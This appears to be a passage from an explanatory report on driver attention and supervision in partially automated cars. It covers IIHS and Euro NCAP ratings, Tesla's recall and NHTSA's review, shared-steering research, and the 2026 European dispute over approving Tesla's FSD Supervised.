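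The IIHS ratings assess a system's design, and a good score doesn't prove that its drivers pay attention. IIHS calls for two kinds of alert within 10 seconds of a driver losing focus, and a third kind or the start of an emergency slowdown within 20. A car can meet that standard and still give its first alert long after it is too late to stop for a red light. The standard is better suited to a driver who has fallen asleep or become absorbed in a phone on a long straight road.

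Euro NCAP also grades assisted driving. Its *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* criticises the Volvo EX30 because drivers have to look away from the road, at a central touchscreen, to see alerts from Pilot Assist. It also calls the car's approach to keeping hands on the wheel unsafe, because the car doesn't lock the driver out even after repeated alerts. Autopilot scored 94% for its safety backup and 30% for "assistance competence".

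Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023 was a much larger test of stricter reminders, though not a controlled one. A software update made Autopilot's visual alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers used automatic steering outside limited-access highways or near traffic controls. It also suspended access for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were supervising.

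NHTSA opened its follow-up inquiry the next April because of crashes in updated cars and the results of its own first tests of them. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Crashes after the update don't prove that it failed, since even a remedy that halved the risk would leave many crashes. To measure the update's effect, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates before and after it on each type of road, but its reporting order doesn't collect the mileage needed to calculate those rates.

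The IIHS ratings and the Autopilot trial both used software from before the recall, so neither shows how well it worked.

### Letting the driver steer too

Some systems stay on when the driver nudges the car sideways within its lane, and others switch their steering off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports an online survey of 1,260 regular users of such systems. Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed this shared steering, while GM's and Tesla's did not. Drivers watched a video of their own make of car overtaking a pickup and trailer whose wheels touched the lane line, then said what they would do.

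Drivers with shared steering were 40% less likely than drivers without it to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely when the pickup was weaving. On a clear road, the two groups gave similar answers about their hands, although drivers with shared steering were already 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side. Mueller suggests that people hesitate to intervene if they then have to keep switching the system back on.

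Each group included one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel, so that difference is unlikely to explain the result. But people who buy Fords and Nissans may differ from those who buy Teslas and GM cars. Respondents also sat at a computer and said what they would do about a hazard the video had already pointed out. Most thought their system allowed shared steering, whether or not it did.

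Shared steering might have prevented some of the Autopilot crashes in which a driver unintentionally switched off the steering. But drivers in the Delft experiment felt less in control when the wheel resisted them. The UN rule limits the force needed to override the steering to 50 newtons. Keeping hands on the wheel didn't prevent crashes on the Swedish test track, where drivers were waiting for the car to act.

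### Announced limits and training

Another remedy is to let drivers experience what the car can't do. In Munich, drivers who had encountered such limits reacted faster to the later failure, but they had encountered five on every commute. A carmaker would struggle to sell a system that needs the driver's help so often, and drivers would get less of this practice as engineers remove the limits.

Koopman argues that a limit helps only if an ordinary driver can recognise it. Few drivers would remember that their car recognises vertical traffic lights but not horizontal ones, and a notice that the car "might not detect all traffic lights" is too vague for them to know what to look for. When a limit is a matter of degree, such as thickening fog or fading lane markings, he thinks the car should detect it, warn the driver and hand over control in an orderly way.

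Written and spoken instruction has worked poorly so far. In the Swedish experiments, a half-hour lesson was little better than a manual at preventing crashes. Koopman expects new owners to be attentive at first and then to settle into whatever habits they learn from how the car behaves.

Practice with real failures looks more promising. In an experiment using a simulated control task, people who had seen a diagnostic aid fail during training later checked it more. Staging a missed red light for a new owner on a public road would be dangerous, and the lesson might go out of date with the next software update. A simulator or closed course would be safer, but nobody has shown that the effect would last through months in which the system drives without fault.

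### Highways only, or earlier notice in town

The simplest way to avoid the shortest takeover windows is to keep the system off streets with intersections and have the car enforce that restriction, as Koopman wants. The UN proposal of May 2026 precisely defines a "highway-like road" as one with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between the directions, and no level crossings or intersections.

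Under that proposal, a car could let drivers take their hands off the wheel on such roads at up to 130 km/h. It would first have to verify the road's features for at least 500 metres or 30 seconds. It would also have to ask for hands on the wheel at least 7 seconds before the road ended, which is about 250 metres at 130 km/h. These restrictions apply only to hands-free driving, so drivers could still use the system elsewhere with their hands on the wheel. A similar limit on the whole system would have ruled out its use on the road near Williston, where a lorry turned across a Tesla's path.

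Restricting systems to highways wouldn't solve the problem of boredom, which is probably worst there, or give drivers more time to correct a sudden drift. It could also lead to more deaths if Tesla's figures are right, because they show as large a reduction in collisions on urban collector roads as on highways. But those figures are observational, and drivers in town have little time to take over, whatever the average crash rate.

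A system that does operate in town could at least give the driver earlier notice of its manoeuvres. Under the UN rule, a car should, where possible, give notice at least 3 seconds before a manoeuvre it starts itself. For an unprotected left turn, this would let the driver check the gap before the car moves, which matters when only 0.8 to 1.5 seconds remain afterwards.

The same idea could help at a red light. At 35 mph, a car that brakes normally starts braking about 49 metres from the line. If the car always displayed a message 3 seconds before braking for a light, at about 96 metres, a driver who saw no message would know something was wrong and would have 5 seconds to react instead of 2. But the driver would have to notice a missing message at one light in hundreds or thousands, which is itself a vigilance task. The driver would also have to look away from the road to read the message,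 unless it appeared on the windscreen.

Information can also encourage drivers to wait before taking over. In the Japanese simulator study, drivers shown only one kind of information let an oncoming vehicle come closer before they took over. The system may also announce a wrong turn, and a confident message could make the driver slower to overrule it.

### The dispute over Tesla in Europe

Tesla's application in Europe turned these questions into a regulatory decision. The company used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, an exemption for new technology that doesn't fit existing rules. Tesla requested five exemptions, three of them about supervision:

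- On highways, the car would start manoeuvres itself and not ask for hands on the wheel as long as it could monitor the driver visually.
- On all other roads, it would do the same.
- The car would not hold back a manoeuvre because it had detected an inattentive driver or was already warning one.

The other two would allow sharper cornering and, in some cases, speeds above the limit to match surrounding traffic.

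Tesla argues that existing rules, written for systems that follow fixed instructions, prevent a system trained on human driving from doing things that are intuitive and safe. It also argues that its camera keeps drivers attentive when their hands are off the wheel. Of 513 million lane changes in North America, 0.6% came within 7 seconds after a prompt to look at the road. In Europe, more than 90% of drivers in Tesla's engineering cars checked a mirror, window or screen before the car crossed the lane line. The European drivers were Tesla's own, however, and the company used a different monitoring system in North America.

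Even if the lane-change figures are right, they don't support the third request well. If only 2.5% of lane changes come soon after any warning, blocking those would inconvenience drivers little. That 2.5% is still nearly 13 million lane changes. Tesla could argue for an exception for emergencies, when staying in a lane is more dangerous than leaving it, but the request is much wider.

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD Supervised for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. RDW said that drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep them available to take over at once, and that the car temporarily locks out drivers who are consistently inattentive. It also said the strict monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. After a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* used the more careful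 phrase "at least as safe as".

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says it ran more than 1,000 tests over 3,000 hours, in heavy city traffic and extreme weather as well as on test tracks, and checked how Tesla had collected its data. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". At the rate Tesla reports, European owners driving by hand would have had about 18 major or minor collisions over that distance, so having none would be impressive. But RDW doesn't define a relevant incident. The average car had also covered only about 600 kilometres with the system on, which gives drivers little time to become complacent.

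A week after the approval, ETSC asked in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) how the car can tell that hands are available, whether one hand is enough, and what happens when the driver is holding a phone. It also asked how much slower drivers react with their hands off the wheel, and how RDW assessed overreliance over weeks and months. The answers would show whether the monitoring does what the approval assumes, but RDW says that commercial confidentiality limits what it can release.

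ETSC also pointed to the two US investigations, into traffic violations and poor visibility. RDW says the American and European versions aren't comparable. If so, both the American failures and Tesla's favorable American collision figures are weaker evidence about the European system.

Marieke Martens studies how people interact with automated vehicles at Eindhoven University of Technology. She said Tesla's system may prevent human errors but also make new ones that people have to correct, which adds a task to driving (Global Times, *The Netherlands becomes 1st European country approving Tesla's self-driving system*, 2026).

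The review's independence is also in dispute. According to The News' *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, emails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla disputed a €365,000 bill for five months of work and that RDW proposed a less thorough review. RDW says it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently.

Lithuania was the first country to recognise the Dutch approval, and by September seven countries, with about 12% of the EU's population, allowed the system, according to UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU*. Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa* reports that a Danish official was impressed by how the system handled rush hour in Copenhagen, while a Finnish official questioned hands-free driving at 80 km/h on icy roads.

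Tesla then made concessions to France, Germany and others. It tightened the driver monitoring, and drivers in Europe now get a strike for looking away during a manoeuvre, according to TechCentral.ie. It also cut how far above the speed limit drivers can set the car, from 50% to 10%. In a 50 km/h zone, this lowered the top setting from 75 to 55 km/h and the hard-braking distance from 31 metres to 17.

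Germany has said it will support EU approval of Tesla's assisted driving system. France opposed the system in its original form, but its transport minister said on 4 December that France would also support approval, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). His ministry asked for closer monitoring of the system's performance on French roads. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed further safety changes that Tesla must make before any EU-wide approval.

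The vote on 15 December passes only if at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote in favour. If it fails, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, according to the Danish road authority.
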